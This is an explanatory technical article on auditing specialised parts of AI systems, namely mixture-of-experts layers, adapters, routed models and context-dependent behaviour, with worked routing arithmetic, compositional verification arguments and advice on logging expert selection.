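# Auditing specialised sub-policies in mixture-of-experts and context-specialised AI models

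## Sub-policies, experts and routers

In machine learning, a policy is the learned or written rule that a system uses to turn an input or situation into an output or action. For example, a chatbot's policy maps a conversation to a reply, and a warehouse robot's policy maps camera images to movements. Many AI systems process different inputs with different parts, or behave differently in different contexts. A sub-policy is a part or mode of a system that governs its behaviour on only some inputs.

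An audit examines a system against a stated claim, such as "the model does not give out customers' addresses", and produces evidence that a second examiner could check. An end-to-end evaluation tests the whole system on a particular set of prompts. If a tester sends a thousand prompts and gets a thousand acceptable replies, some sub-policies may have run on nearly all of them and others on none. A component audit assesses one part of the system, and its difficulty depends a good deal on how clearly that part is separated from the rest.

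### Four kinds of specialised part

Whole models behind a router have the clearest boundary. The router is the component that decides which expert, module or model handles an input. A chat service might use one to send short factual questions to a small, cheap model and long programming jobs to a large one. Each model has its own weights (the learned numbers that fix what a network computes), so an auditor with access can run it alone on any input and read a finished answer. The auditor also needs to examine the router, because it is itself a policy and can send a request to a model that the operator never meant to handle it.

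Separately trained modules are easy to identify but harder to run alone. An adapter is a small set of added weights that specialises an existing model for a task. In *Mixture-of-Experts*, ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) describe adapting a 35-billion-parameter model for audio, video and text by freezing the original weights and training only the adapters. An auditor can attach an adapter, detach it and compare the model's behaviour in each case. But the adapter computes nothing useful without the underlying model, so any finding about the adapter applies to the two together.

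A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few run for each token (a word, word fragment or punctuation mark). The name does not imply knowledge of a subject, and researchers disagree about whether experts specialise by subject at all. Each expert has its own weights but is otherwise not very separate from the rest of the model, and developers usually train the experts, the router and the other parts together. An expert receives numbers from earlier layers and outputs numbers for later layers, so an auditor cannot give it a question and read its answer.

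When a single network behaves differently in different contexts, no boundary within it separates the sub-policies. A model might use the same weights to write careful code for one sort of customer and careless code for another, so the auditor has no separate component to remove. The sub-policy exists only as a pattern across inputs, and where the auditor draws its limits depends on which contexts they think to compare.

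One product can combine all of these. A company may put an MoE model behind a router, add an adapter for legal work, and find that the system behaves differently when the prompt mentions a court.

### The mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

A language model represents each token of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the usual design, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many and adds a router.

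MoE layers are meant to save computation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that a larger feed-forward network gives the model more capacity but also adds computation for every token. An MoE layer adds the capacity but leaves most of it idle at any moment. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, compared an ordinary ("dense") model with an MoE model, each using 1.3 billion parameters per token. The MoE model reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the training tokens, but it still took about half the time because its extra memory demands slowed each step. Nobody designed the division of labour among experts to be easy to inspect. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, call it an open question whether sparse routing makes a model easier to interpret, and argue from their own experiments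 that it does.

Take a layer with four experts, of which two run for each token. The token's vector, x, arrives at the router, which in most designs is a single learned matrix. Multiplying x by this matrix gives one score per expert. Suppose the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)]

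Top-k routing runs only the k experts with the highest router scores, here experts 1 and 2. Their softmax weights, 0.64 and 0.24, add up to 0.88, and many models divide both by this total so that they sum to 1.

| Expert | Router score | exp(score) | Softmax weight | Weight after top-2 and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 |
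| 4 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |

The number that multiplies a selected expert's output before the layer adds the outputs together is the routing weight, g. Each selected expert Eᵢ applies its own feed-forward network to the same x, and the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) = 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x).

Experts 3 and 4 have weight zero, so the computer never runs them. The model then adds y to the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer updates by adding its output. Because each layer only adds to this vector, an analyst can split its final value into contributions from individual components. Much of the work on attributing outputs to experts relies on this decomposition.

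The next MoE layer has its own router and repeats the procedure on the updated vector. Two tokens in one sentence can therefore take different paths. ElKady and colleagues point out that the same word can also go to different experts in different contexts.

A high routing weight does not guarantee a large effect. Herbst and colleagues note that selection only lets an expert process a token, and that the expert may still output a vector near zero. In the example, 0.73 multiplies E₁(x), so the expert's contribution also depends on the size and direction of E₁(x).

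Models also differ in how they calculate the weights. OLMoE uses the softmax values unchanged, so its weights in the example would be 0.64 and 0.24. ElKady and colleagues list Mixtral and DeepSeek among the models that rescale, and explain that without rescaling, a router that spreads its probability over many experts may leave the selected few with so little that the layer's output shrinks. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, discarded the lower scores before applying softmax, which gives the same 0.73 and 0.27. An auditor comparing routing weights between two models needs to know which method each one uses.

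Top-k selection can make a layer's output jump after a tiny change in its input. If another token has scores of 2, 0.51, 0.49 and −1, experts 1 and 2 run, with rescaled weights of 0.82 and 0.18. If a tiny change in the input then moves the middle scores to 0.49 and 0.51, expert 3 replaces expert 2 at the same weight of 0.18, so the output jumps by 0.18 × [E₃(x) − E₂(x)]. For example, if one coordinate of the output is 1 for expert 1, 5 for expert 2 and −5 for expert 3, the layer's value at that coordinate goes from 1.74 to −0.10. The jump stays about this large however small the change in the input is, provided that the two scores still cross.

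Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary discontinuities" but said they had not yet seen them cause trouble in practice. This is some reassurance that such models work, but the jumps can still complicate an audit, because two prompts that differ by a comma may test different experts. Some designs avoid the jumps. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites ReMoE, which replaces softmax and top-k selection with a continuous function.

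### Shared experts and load balancing

Some MoE layers also contain a shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of the router's choices. According to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), shared experts should learn common features, leaving the routed experts free to specialise. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size and compute. One ran 4 of its 32 routed experts on each token, and the other ran a shared expert plus 3 of 31 routed ones. The model with the shared expert did slightly worse. They attributed this to lost flexibility, since the number of possible expert combinations in a layer fell from 35,960 to 4,495, and they left shared experts out of OLMoE. Several later and much larger models still use them, so this one small-scale comparison has not settled whether shared experts help.

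A shared expert is hardly a sub-policy, because it processes every token, and a fault in it can affect all of them. The same is true of the attention layers, the routers and the embeddings (the table that gives each token its first vector). An auditor who managed to examine every routed expert would still have missed these components.

Load balancing encourages a router to use the experts evenly during training. Without it, routers tend to keep choosing the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this imbalance reinforces itself, because the favoured experts train faster and the router then selects them even more. When Muennighoff and colleagues removed load balancing, the first MoE layer initially sent every token to a single expert. It later began to use a second one, but the others remained largely unused while still taking up memory.

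The common remedy is an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For N experts it is

N × Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. In a layer with 64 experts that sends each token to only one of them, the term equals 1 when traffic and probability are perfectly even and 64 when one expert takes everything with certainty. OLMoE's developers multiplied the term by 0.01 before adding it to the main loss, so it nudges the router without dominating what the model learns.

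Balancing traffic across experts sends some tokens to an expert that is not their best match, and ElKady and colleagues warn that too much balancing reduces the specialisation that makes MoE useful. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that balancing is one reason why earlier studies found little evidence of specialised experts. An auditor can also learn very little from an even spread of traffic, because the developers trained for it and experts with equal traffic may differ greatly in importance.

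Other models balance by adjusting the selection directly. In Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot, the router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1 and adds an expert-specific correction. It picks the experts with the highest sums but computes the routing weights from the uncorrected scores, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). An expert can thus be selected because of its correction and still receive a small routing weight, which would not show up in a log that recorded only which experts ran.

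### From 1991 to current models

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) introduced a procedure for training systems of many separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. They demonstrated it on a vowel discrimination task, which the procedure divided into subtasks that very simple networks could solve.

In that early work, the mixture was the whole model. Shazeer and colleagues (2017) credit Eigen and colleagues (2013) with placing several mixtures, each with its own router, inside one deep network. Their own contribution was to make the selection of experts sparse, which limits computation at large scale. They put MoE layers with up to thousands of experts between the layers of recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, and reached 137 billion parameters. With computation per word held roughly constant,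 a version with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than a comparable model without the extra experts.

When the mixture is the whole model, an expert's output is a candidate answer, which an auditor can mark right or wrong. Moving experts inside a deep network changed this, because each expert's output is then a vector whose significance depends on everything the network computes afterwards.

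OLMoE-1B-7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, has 16 layers with 64 experts in each, 8 of which run for each token (*Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, 2025). Each layer therefore has about 4.4 billion possible sets of experts, compared with 28 in Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8. Across all 16 layers, one token has around 10¹⁵⁴ possible paths. Processing 500 tokens takes 64,000 expert runs. No test suite can cover the possible sets even in one layer, so an audit has to rest on some argument about which of them matter.

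Current large models use experts on a much larger scale. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and its weights became public ten days later (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 92 of them MoE layers with 896 experts to choose from in each. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model for programming, has a less extreme design (Mint, *Amazon launches Ergo*).

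| Model | Routed experts per MoE layer | Routed experts active per token | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active | Possible sets in one layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 6.9 billion / 1.3 billion | 4.4 × 10⁹ | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Amazon Ergo | 256 | 8 | 1 | 1.1 trillion / 55 billion | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | Mint |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 7.2 × 10³³ | *Kimi K3*; *GC-MoE K3* |

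Kimi K3 has 82,432 routed experts in total. An auditor who spent one minute on each would need 57 days of continuous work and would learn nothing about how the experts act in combination.

### Observing a component and intervening on it

Observation records which experts ran, with what routing weights, and what they output, without changing the system. ElKady and colleagues did this for Qwen3-Omni, a model for audio, video and text with 48 MoE layers of 128 experts. They ran material on 13 video topics through it and measured how similar the sets of experts used for the same kind of token, such as audio, remained when the topic changed. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of experts, the average was 0.97 over the first 28 layers and 0.88 over all 48. They interpret this as early layers routing by type of signal and later ones increasingly by meaning. That may well be right, but the figures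 only measure where tokens went. Testing whether sending the tokens elsewhere would have changed the model's answers requires changing the system.

Such a change is an intervention. The basic form is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output to see what changes. The layer with four experts allows more than one kind of ablation. Setting expert 2's output to zero leaves y = 0.73 E₁(x), and the effect on the model's answer measures expert 2's contribution. Barring the router from choosing expert 2 replaces it with expert 3, rescales the weights to 0.88 for expert 1 and 0.12 for expert 3, and measures how well the layer performs without expert 2. The two results can differ widely, so a claim that an expert "matters" means little unless the auditor specifies the intervention.

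Auditors can apply either approach to units smaller than an expert. An expert contains many neurons, each of which may be monosemantic, responding to one concept, or polysemantic, responding to several unrelated ones. For polysemantic neurons, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) as a few active features that people can often interpret. This takes a lot of computation, as Herbst and colleagues stress, because each layer needs its own SAE. An auditor can use an SAE for observation, by reading activations, or for intervention, by switching a feature off and running the rest of the model.

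All of this evidence comes from particular inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs auditors used to test a system and the inputs it receives in use. In a routed system, it can change how often each part runs as well as what each part receives.

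## When assessing the parts tells you about the whole

An auditor first has to decide which claim the audit should support, and then whether tests of components can support it. Suppose a shop's customer-service system runs on an MoE model and is supposed to refuse requests for other customers' addresses. The auditor suspects that one expert helps it refuse. The table lists five claims the auditor might make, from weak to strong.

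| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes part in refusals | Records of it running, with sizeable outputs, during refusals | It does the same during every other kind of answer |
| It does only refusals | Records from a wide range of other inputs, on which it stays idle or has no effect | Refusals work just as well without it |
| Refusals depend on it | An intervention: refusals fail when the auditor removes it | It has other jobs too |
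| It is safe on the inputs it receives | Tests on the inputs that the router sends it in use, and a definition of a safe output | Some other part gives out addresses |
| The system is safe | Evidence that covers every part, the router and the way they combine | The system fails on inputs unlike those in the audit |

The claims are ordered by how much of the system the evidence has to cover, and a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, two experts could both handle only refusals, so that removing either one alone changes nothing. By contrast, refusals depend on the embedding table, but so does everything else the model does.

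No number of address requests can establish that "it does only refusals", because that claim is about all the inputs that have nothing to do with addresses.

An auditor has to define "safe" before testing for it, for example as "gives out an address in fewer than one in 10,000 requests". That definition works for a whole model, which produces text, but an expert outputs only a vector. To call an expert safe, the auditor has to specify what the rest of the model does with that vector, so the claim also covers the rest of the model.

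### Four conditions for carrying a result over

If each part has been shown to be safe on the inputs it receives, we can conclude that the system is safe, but only under four conditions.

**The auditor knows which inputs the part receives, and something enforces that limit.** Testing a model only on refund questions shows only how it handles refund questions. A filter that rejects all other inputs would keep that result relevant, but a learned router that usually sends the model refund questions would not, unless someone has measured how often it does so.

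**The parts meet at a narrow interface.** What passes from one part to the next should be limited enough for the auditor to describe and check. An auditor can do this for a short form with four fields, but not for a vector of several thousand numbers with no agreed meaning.

**The way the system combines its parts preserves the property.** If no model ever prints an address, and the system passes on one model's reply unchanged, the system never prints an address. But if the system joins two replies, one model could supply the street and another the house number, so the customer would receive the address even though each reply passed its test.

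**The parts stay fixed.** A result belongs to the weights that the auditor tested.

Software engineers use the same idea in a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption does. The analyst checks that each component meets its guarantee under its assumption, and then checks that every guarantee satisfies the assumptions of the components that rely on it. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli and explains that it is appealing because a system built from many components can be much harder to check than the components are.

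Machine-learning components rarely come with absolute guarantees, but the method can also work with probabilistic ones. *ScenicProver* (2025) describes a tool that accepts components ranging from readable code to opaque networks, tests each against its contract in simulation, and combines the results into a probabilistic guarantee for the system. When a developer changes one component, only that component needs new tests. This relaxes the requirement that parts stay fixed, because the old argument still holds if the replacement part meets the old contract.

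*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns machines controlled by software, notes that when an analyst combines probabilistic guarantees, each must keep its assumptions about the distribution of inputs. For example, if a failure rate of one in a thousand applies to requests like those that arrived in March, the analyst must state that condition along with the rate.

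### Compositional verification in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, rewarding it for good outcomes. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build a reinforcement learning system from separately trained sub-policies so that tests of the parts support a claim about the whole. Its main example is a labyrinth with lava in some of the rooms. The system must have at least a 0.95 probability of getting from one corner to another without touching the lava. Each sub-policy crosses one room, and a higher-level policy chooses which sub-policy runs next.

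Every sub-policy has a specification with four elements:

- **entry conditions**, the set of states from which it may start;
- **exit conditions**, the set of states in which it should finish;
- a time limit;
- a success threshold p, the minimum probability of reaching an exit state in time, starting from *any* entry state.

The designer also has to ensure that, for any two sub-policies, the exit set of one lies either entirely inside the other's entry set or entirely outside it. Wherever a given sub-policy finishes successfully, the same next sub-policies are then available.

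Given all this, Neary and colleagues build a simplified model of the system in which each sub-policy succeeds with probability exactly p and any failure ends the run. Their theorem states that if every sub-policy meets its threshold, the real system succeeds at least as often as the simplified one. For a fixed route through five rooms with a threshold of 0.95 each, the bound is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

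The success probabilities can be multiplied here without assuming independence, because each sub-policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95 from every entry state, wherever the previous one stopped. The product is a lower bound, and the real system may do better.

Five parts that each look reliable can therefore leave a system that might fail nearly a quarter of the time. Guaranteeing a success rate of 0.95 over five rooms requires a rate of about 0.99 from each sub-policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the same work, reports experiments that show this. The algorithm first planned a short route past the lava with only four sub-policies, but one of them reached a success rate of just 0.88 after using its whole training budget. The algorithm then switched to a five-room route that avoided the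 lava, set each threshold at 0.99, and met the overall target.

The guarantee depends heavily on the handovers. In one version of the labyrinth, the system rolls a ball, and a valid handover state has the ball within 0.5 metres of a given point and moving no faster than 0.5 metres per second. If the designer had left the speed limit out of the second sub-policy's exit conditions, and that sub-policy had learned to arrive at 2 metres per second, it would still pass its own test at 0.95. The third sub-policy would also pass, because its testers start the ball slowly. But in the assembled system, the third sub-policy would always start outside its entry set, where nobody has measured its success rate. The guaranteed minimum for the route would fall from 0.77 to zero, although the ball might still get through.

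Measuring the thresholds raises a less visible problem, because the theorem requires the success rate from the *worst* entry state. In the grid version of the labyrinth, Neary and colleagues instead estimated each sub-policy's average success rate, using 300 runs from randomly chosen entry states. If a sub-policy always succeeds from nine entry states and succeeds half the time from a tenth, its average is 0.95 and its worst case is 0.5. If the previous sub-policy always stopped in that tenth state, the next one would succeed only half the time. The sample size also matters, because even 300 successes in 300 runs would support only a rate of about 0.99 or more at 95% confidence. The researchers acknowledge that these are rough estimates of the lower bound. They also compared the predictions with the measured success of the whole system and found a close match, so the approximation caused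 little error in their labyrinths. An auditor who used the same approximation elsewhere would want to repeat that comparison.

When the conditions hold, the benefit is considerable. Neary and colleagues arranged the same six rooms into four labyrinths and trained on them in turn. By the fourth, they could assemble a route entirely from existing sub-policies and predict, before taking any steps in the new labyrinth, that it would meet the 0.95 target. This was possible because they had changed each sub-policy's observations to give its position relative to its own entry point instead of the start of the labyrinth, so it no longer depended on where its room was.

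This kind of isolation is hard to reproduce with language models. In the proof, each sub-policy can use only what it has observed since it took over. A language model that takes over a conversation normally reads everything before that point, including anything another model wrote. Its entry condition is therefore a set of possible conversations, and nobody has a usable description of which conversations it will behave well from.

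### When a solver can check everything at once

Some mixtures of experts are simple enough for a computer to check exhaustively. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) built policies whose experts are decision trees. Each tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the input that lead to an action. They trained these policies to imitate neural networks that had learned to play simple control games. In the version with a hard gate, the router picks the expert with the highest score, and that expert alone chooses the action.

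As in an MoE layer, the router applies softmax to weighted sums of the inputs. The exponentials in softmax are difficult for solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. But the hard gate uses only the largest score, and the exponentials don't change which score that is, so Vasic and colleagues could leave them out and compare the weighted sums directly. This leaves linear inequalities and yes-or-no branches, which a solver can handle.

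They tested this on CartPole, a game in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. They used the solver Z3 to search for any permitted starting state from which the pole would tilt too far, and it found none for any of the policies they checked. This search covers every permitted starting state, while a test on sampled states covers only some. Policies with two experts took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds to verify, and those with eight took up to 336 seconds.

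The result covers only ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the cart's physics. It applies to the decision trees, not to the neural network they imitate. On CartPole, the best trees chose the same action as the network more than 99% of the time, but the verified property might not hold for the network in the remaining cases.

The best CartPole policies also show that judging experts one at a time can be misleading. Each policy had two experts, both trees with no questions in them. One always pushed left, and the other always pushed right. Either expert alone would knock the pole over, so both would fail a component test. The system works only because the router, a single inequality in the position and speed of the cart and the pole, switches between them at the right moments. The solver could establish safety because it analysed the router, the experts and the cart's motion together.

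A failed component test is therefore weak evidence that the system is unsafe, but it suggests where to aim an end-to-end test. The method also does not extend easily to the MoE layers in language models. Vasic and colleagues left for future work mixtures that average their experts' outputs, and they judged that encoding neural networks directly for this kind of solver does not scale to networks of any reasonable size.

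### Stable parts, unstable system

In the CartPole example, bad parts combine into a good system. Good parts can also combine into a bad one, even when the auditor has tested each part on every possible input.

Take a system whose state is a pair of numbers, (x, y), and two rules for updating it:

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]], which turns (x, y) into (2y, 0);

B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]], which turns (x, y) into (0, 2x).

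Apply A twice to any state and the result is (0, 0). The same is true of B. An auditor who tests either rule alone will find that it brings every state to zero within two steps, and this is a proof that covers all inputs. Now start from (1, 0) and alternate, beginning with B:

(1, 0) → (0, 2) → (4, 0) → (0, 8) → (16, 0) → …

The state grows by a factor of four every two steps. After 20 steps the first number is over a million.

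Control engineers call this a switched system, meaning a family of subsystems and a rule for switching between them. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) surveys three problems: finding when a system stays stable under every possible switching order, finding when it stays stable under useful classes of orders, and constructing an order that makes it stable. *The Joint Spectral Radius* (Jungers, 2009) gives an example in which neither rule is as extreme as A or B. Each of its two matrices eventually shrinks the state by about 6% per step when used alone, but alternating them multiplies the state by about 1.75 every two steps in the long run.

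The joint spectral radius is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any switching order can produce. According to *Polynomial Norms* (2017), a switched linear system is stable exactly when this number is below 1. For rules A and B it is 2, although each rule alone has a long-run growth factor of zero.

*Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, by Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, explains that a system that switches between stable parts remains stable if it switches slowly enough. With A and B, a router that had to keep each rule for at least two steps would always bring the state to zero. An auditor could then combine the component results with a check that the router switches slowly enough. Testing a selection of switching orders is less reliable. *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, by Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov, proves that for some pairs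 of matrices, every repeating order brings the state to zero but some order that never repeats does not.

The auditor can also check that no rule ever increases the size of the state in a single step, measuring size the same way for every rule. If every rule passes, no sequence of rules can enlarge the state. Knowing that each rule eventually reaches zero when used alone gives no such guarantee once the system switches between rules. Rule A fails the single-step test because it turns (0, 1) into (2, 0). Engineers often look for a shared measure that every part decreases, called a common Lyapunov function. *Stability of switched systems*, by Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, gives an algebraic condition on the matrices that guarantees one exists.

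Language models are not linear systems, so none of these formulas applies to them directly. But the counterexample shows that stable parts don't guarantee a stable whole. Two models might each stop changing a document after a couple of passes when editing alone, yet keep making it longer indefinitely when they take turns. Any system that feeds one part's output into another needs tests of the parts running in sequence as well as tests of each part alone.

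### Adding up failures behind a router

The arithmetic is much easier when a router picks one model for each request and returns that model's answer unchanged. If pᵢ is the share of requests that go to model i, and fᵢ is the share of those requests on which it fails, the failure rate of the system is

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … = Σ pᵢfᵢ.

The formula is exact because each request goes to one model, and any failure on that request comes from that model. The table below applies the formula to three models under two traffic patterns.

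| Model | Failure rate | Traffic at the audit | Contribution | Traffic later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.090% | 80% | 0.080% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.9% | 0.020% | 10% | 0.020% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% | 10% | 0.500% |
| System | | 100% | 0.11% | 100% | 0.60% |

The system fails more than five times as often in the second case, though no model changed. Model 3 accounted for about 4% of failures at the time of the audit and for 83% later.

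An end-to-end test at the time of the audit could easily have missed the problem. A random sample of 10,000 requests would include about ten for model 3, and there is a 60% chance that it would handle all ten correctly. A component audit of model 3 with 1,000 requests would find about 50 failures. The component audit is clearly the better tool here, and auditors can use the formula to draw a conclusion about the whole system from the results.

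An auditor can also use the formula to bound the system's failure rate without knowing future traffic. However the router assigns requests, the system cannot fail more often than its worst model, here 5%, as long as the individual failure rates hold. If the operator caps model 3's share of traffic at 1%, the worst case drops to about 0.25%, which occurs when model 2 handles 99% of requests and model 3 handles 1%.

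The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the failure rates are constant. The rate fᵢ is model i's failure rate on the requests the router sends it. If model 3's traffic rises from 0.1% to 10%, it is probably receiving new kinds of request, and its old failure rate may not apply to them. A benchmark that ignores the router has the same problem. If the router reserves model 3 for the hardest questions, the formula should use its failure rate on those questions, not on average ones.

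The formula also applies to single requests. When different models answer successive turns of one conversation, each model's input includes the earlier models' replies, so their order can matter, as it did for A and B.

### Why the formula fails inside an MoE layer

An MoE layer also has a router, but its routing weights are not traffic shares, even though they are rescaled to add up to 1. In the layer with four experts, the weights were 0.73 and 0.27. Expert 1 did not handle 73% of the requests, because both experts ran on the same token and the layer added their weighted outputs.

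The experts also have no individual failure rates to pair with their weights, because a failure occurs only when the whole model writes something it should not. The experts' combined output passes through all the later layers before it becomes text. Those layers are nonlinear, so their output for a sum of inputs generally differs from the sum of their outputs for each input.

Suppose, for example, that a coordinate of the residual stream starts at zero and that two experts' outputs, scaled by their routing weights, each add 0.6 to it. A later neuron outputs the amount by which this coordinate exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. One expert alone brings the coordinate to 0.6, so the neuron outputs zero, but both together bring it to 1.2, so the neuron outputs 0.2. If activity in that neuron leads the model to reveal an address, the leak occurs only when both experts contribute. Averaging the results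 of separate tests would predict no leaks. Contributions of +3 and −3 would cause the opposite error, because the first expert would look dangerous when tested alone, but the second would cancel its contribution in use.

Attention makes an expert's effect even harder to confine, because the expert's output at one token can change the model's answer many tokens later, at tokens the expert never processed. Measuring how large these effects are in trained models requires experiments that remove experts one at a time and in combination.

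### Applying the conditions to each kind of part

The four kinds of specialised part meet the conditions to very different degrees.

| Kind of part | Known and enforced inputs | Narrow interface | Combination that preserves the property | Fixed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole models behind a router | Possible, if the operator records and restricts routing | Yes, usually text | Yes for failures on single requests; uncertain for long exchanges | Until someone updates a model or the router |
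| Adapters | Often, since the operator chooses when to attach one | No, an adapter works inside the model's own layers | Only for the exact pairing that the auditor tested | Until someone changes the adapter or the model beneath it |
| Experts in an MoE layer | An auditor can record them, but learned components determine them | No, each expert writes to the residual stream | No, the layer adds outputs and later layers transform the sum | While the developer leaves all the weights alone |
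| Contexts within one network | Only if a filter outside the network separates them | No boundary exists | No separate parts to combine | Any further training can alter every context |

Component audits are best suited to systems in which a router chooses between whole models. A model can write almost anything, but an auditor can read the text and a filter can check it. The operator can also restrict what each model receives, for example by keeping medical questions away from a model that nobody has tested on them. If the router's choices are logged and each request goes to only one model, component tests can support a claim about how often the whole system fails.

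An adapter attached to its model behaves as a whole model, so the auditor can treat the pair as one of several models behind a router. The result for one pair does not apply to the same adapter on an updated model, or to two adapters attached at once.

Tests of an MoE expert can support the claim that it takes part in a behaviour, or that the behaviour depends on it. If they also cover a wide enough range of other inputs, they can give some support to the claim that the expert does only one thing. They cannot establish that the system is safe, because an expert fails the conditions on interface and combination however carefully the auditor examines it. To support a safety claim, the auditor has to test the finished model, and can use the component results to choose prompts. For example, if refusals depend on one expert, prompts that lead the router away from it are an obvious first choice.

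An auditor has even less to isolate in a network that behaves differently in different contexts. Testing it on legal prompts and on medical prompts gives two end-to-end results. The traffic formula can combine them if every request clearly belongs to one context and the auditor knows each context's share of requests. Neither result covers a request from a doctor facing a lawsuit, which belongs to both contexts.

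## Recording which inputs reach which expert

To find out what an expert in an MoE layer receives, an auditor has to run text through the model and record which experts the router selects for each token in each layer.

### What to log

The smallest log lists only the experts that the router selected. An auditor who keeps only this list cannot tell a clear choice from a near-tie. In the earlier four-expert layer, the router scores (2, 1, 0, −1) and (2, 0.51, 0.49, −1) both produce the entry "experts 1 and 2". The list also leaves out the routing weights.

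A fuller log stores the router's scores for all the experts, including those that did not run. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses these scores to calculate a routing margin, which is an expert's score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts. Expert 2's margin is 1 for the first token above and 0.02 for the second. However, the full distribution for Kimi K3 takes 82,432 numbers per token, compared with 1,472 for the list of selected experts. At two bytes per number, a million tokens fill about 165 gigabytes. Averages of the full distribution can also mislead, because they include probability assigned to experts that did not run and so had no effect on the output.

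Neither log records the experts' outputs. The auditor can also store the length of each expert's output vector multiplied by its routing weight, g‖E(x)‖. This shows when an expert receives a high routing weight but adds almost nothing to the residual stream. It doesn't show when two large outputs cancel each other, because it doesn't record their directions.

Each entry should also include the token, its position and the document it came from. Several of the problems below are impossible to spot without them.

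### What random routing would give

Most claims about specialisation rest on a few summary measures, and each measure needs a baseline. The table gives baseline values for a router that picks 8 of 64 experts at random for every token.

| Measure | Definition | Value under random routing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Share of tokens on which an expert runs | 8/64 = 12.5% |
| Mean routing weight | Average weight over all tokens, counting zero when the expert is idle | 1/64 ≈ 1.6%, if the weights for each token add up to 1 |
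| Jaccard overlap | Experts in both of two sets, divided by experts in either | About 0.07 for two sets of eight |
| Gini coefficient | Inequality of the experts' shares, from 0 (all equal) to nearly 1 (one takes everything) | 0 in the long run |
| Divergence from the base rate | How far an expert's mix of inputs differs from the layer's | 0 in the long run |

The Jaccard baseline is 1/15, or about 0.07. Each of the eight experts in one set has a one-in-eight chance of being in the other, so on average the sets share one expert and contain 15 different experts between them.

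For experts with shares c₁ to c_E, the Gini coefficient is

Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2E Σᵢ cᵢ).

For divergence, let p(u) be the share of all tokens that come from text of type u, and p(u | i) the same share among the tokens that expert i receives. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σᵤ p(u | i) ln [p(u | i) / p(u)].

Herbst and colleagues use a specialisation score built on the same comparison, which is 0 when an expert processes tokens in the same proportions as the layer average. They also note that experts can receive vastly different numbers of tokens. The baseline depends on this number. With m types of text, random routing gives an expert that receives n tokens an average D of about (m − 1)/(2n). For 16 types of text, that is 0.25 for an expert with 30 tokens and 0.0025 for one with 3,000. An auditor who ranks experts by raw divergence will therefore tend to put rarely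 used experts at the top, whether or not they specialise.

Mean routing weights can also mislead when they are averaged by rank, because they don't show which experts were used. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports the mean weight of the highest-ranked expert, the second-highest and so on, for medical, mathematical and remote-sensing inputs. For a given type of token (text or image), these profiles were similar across the three subjects, but they could be just as similar if each subject used entirely different experts.

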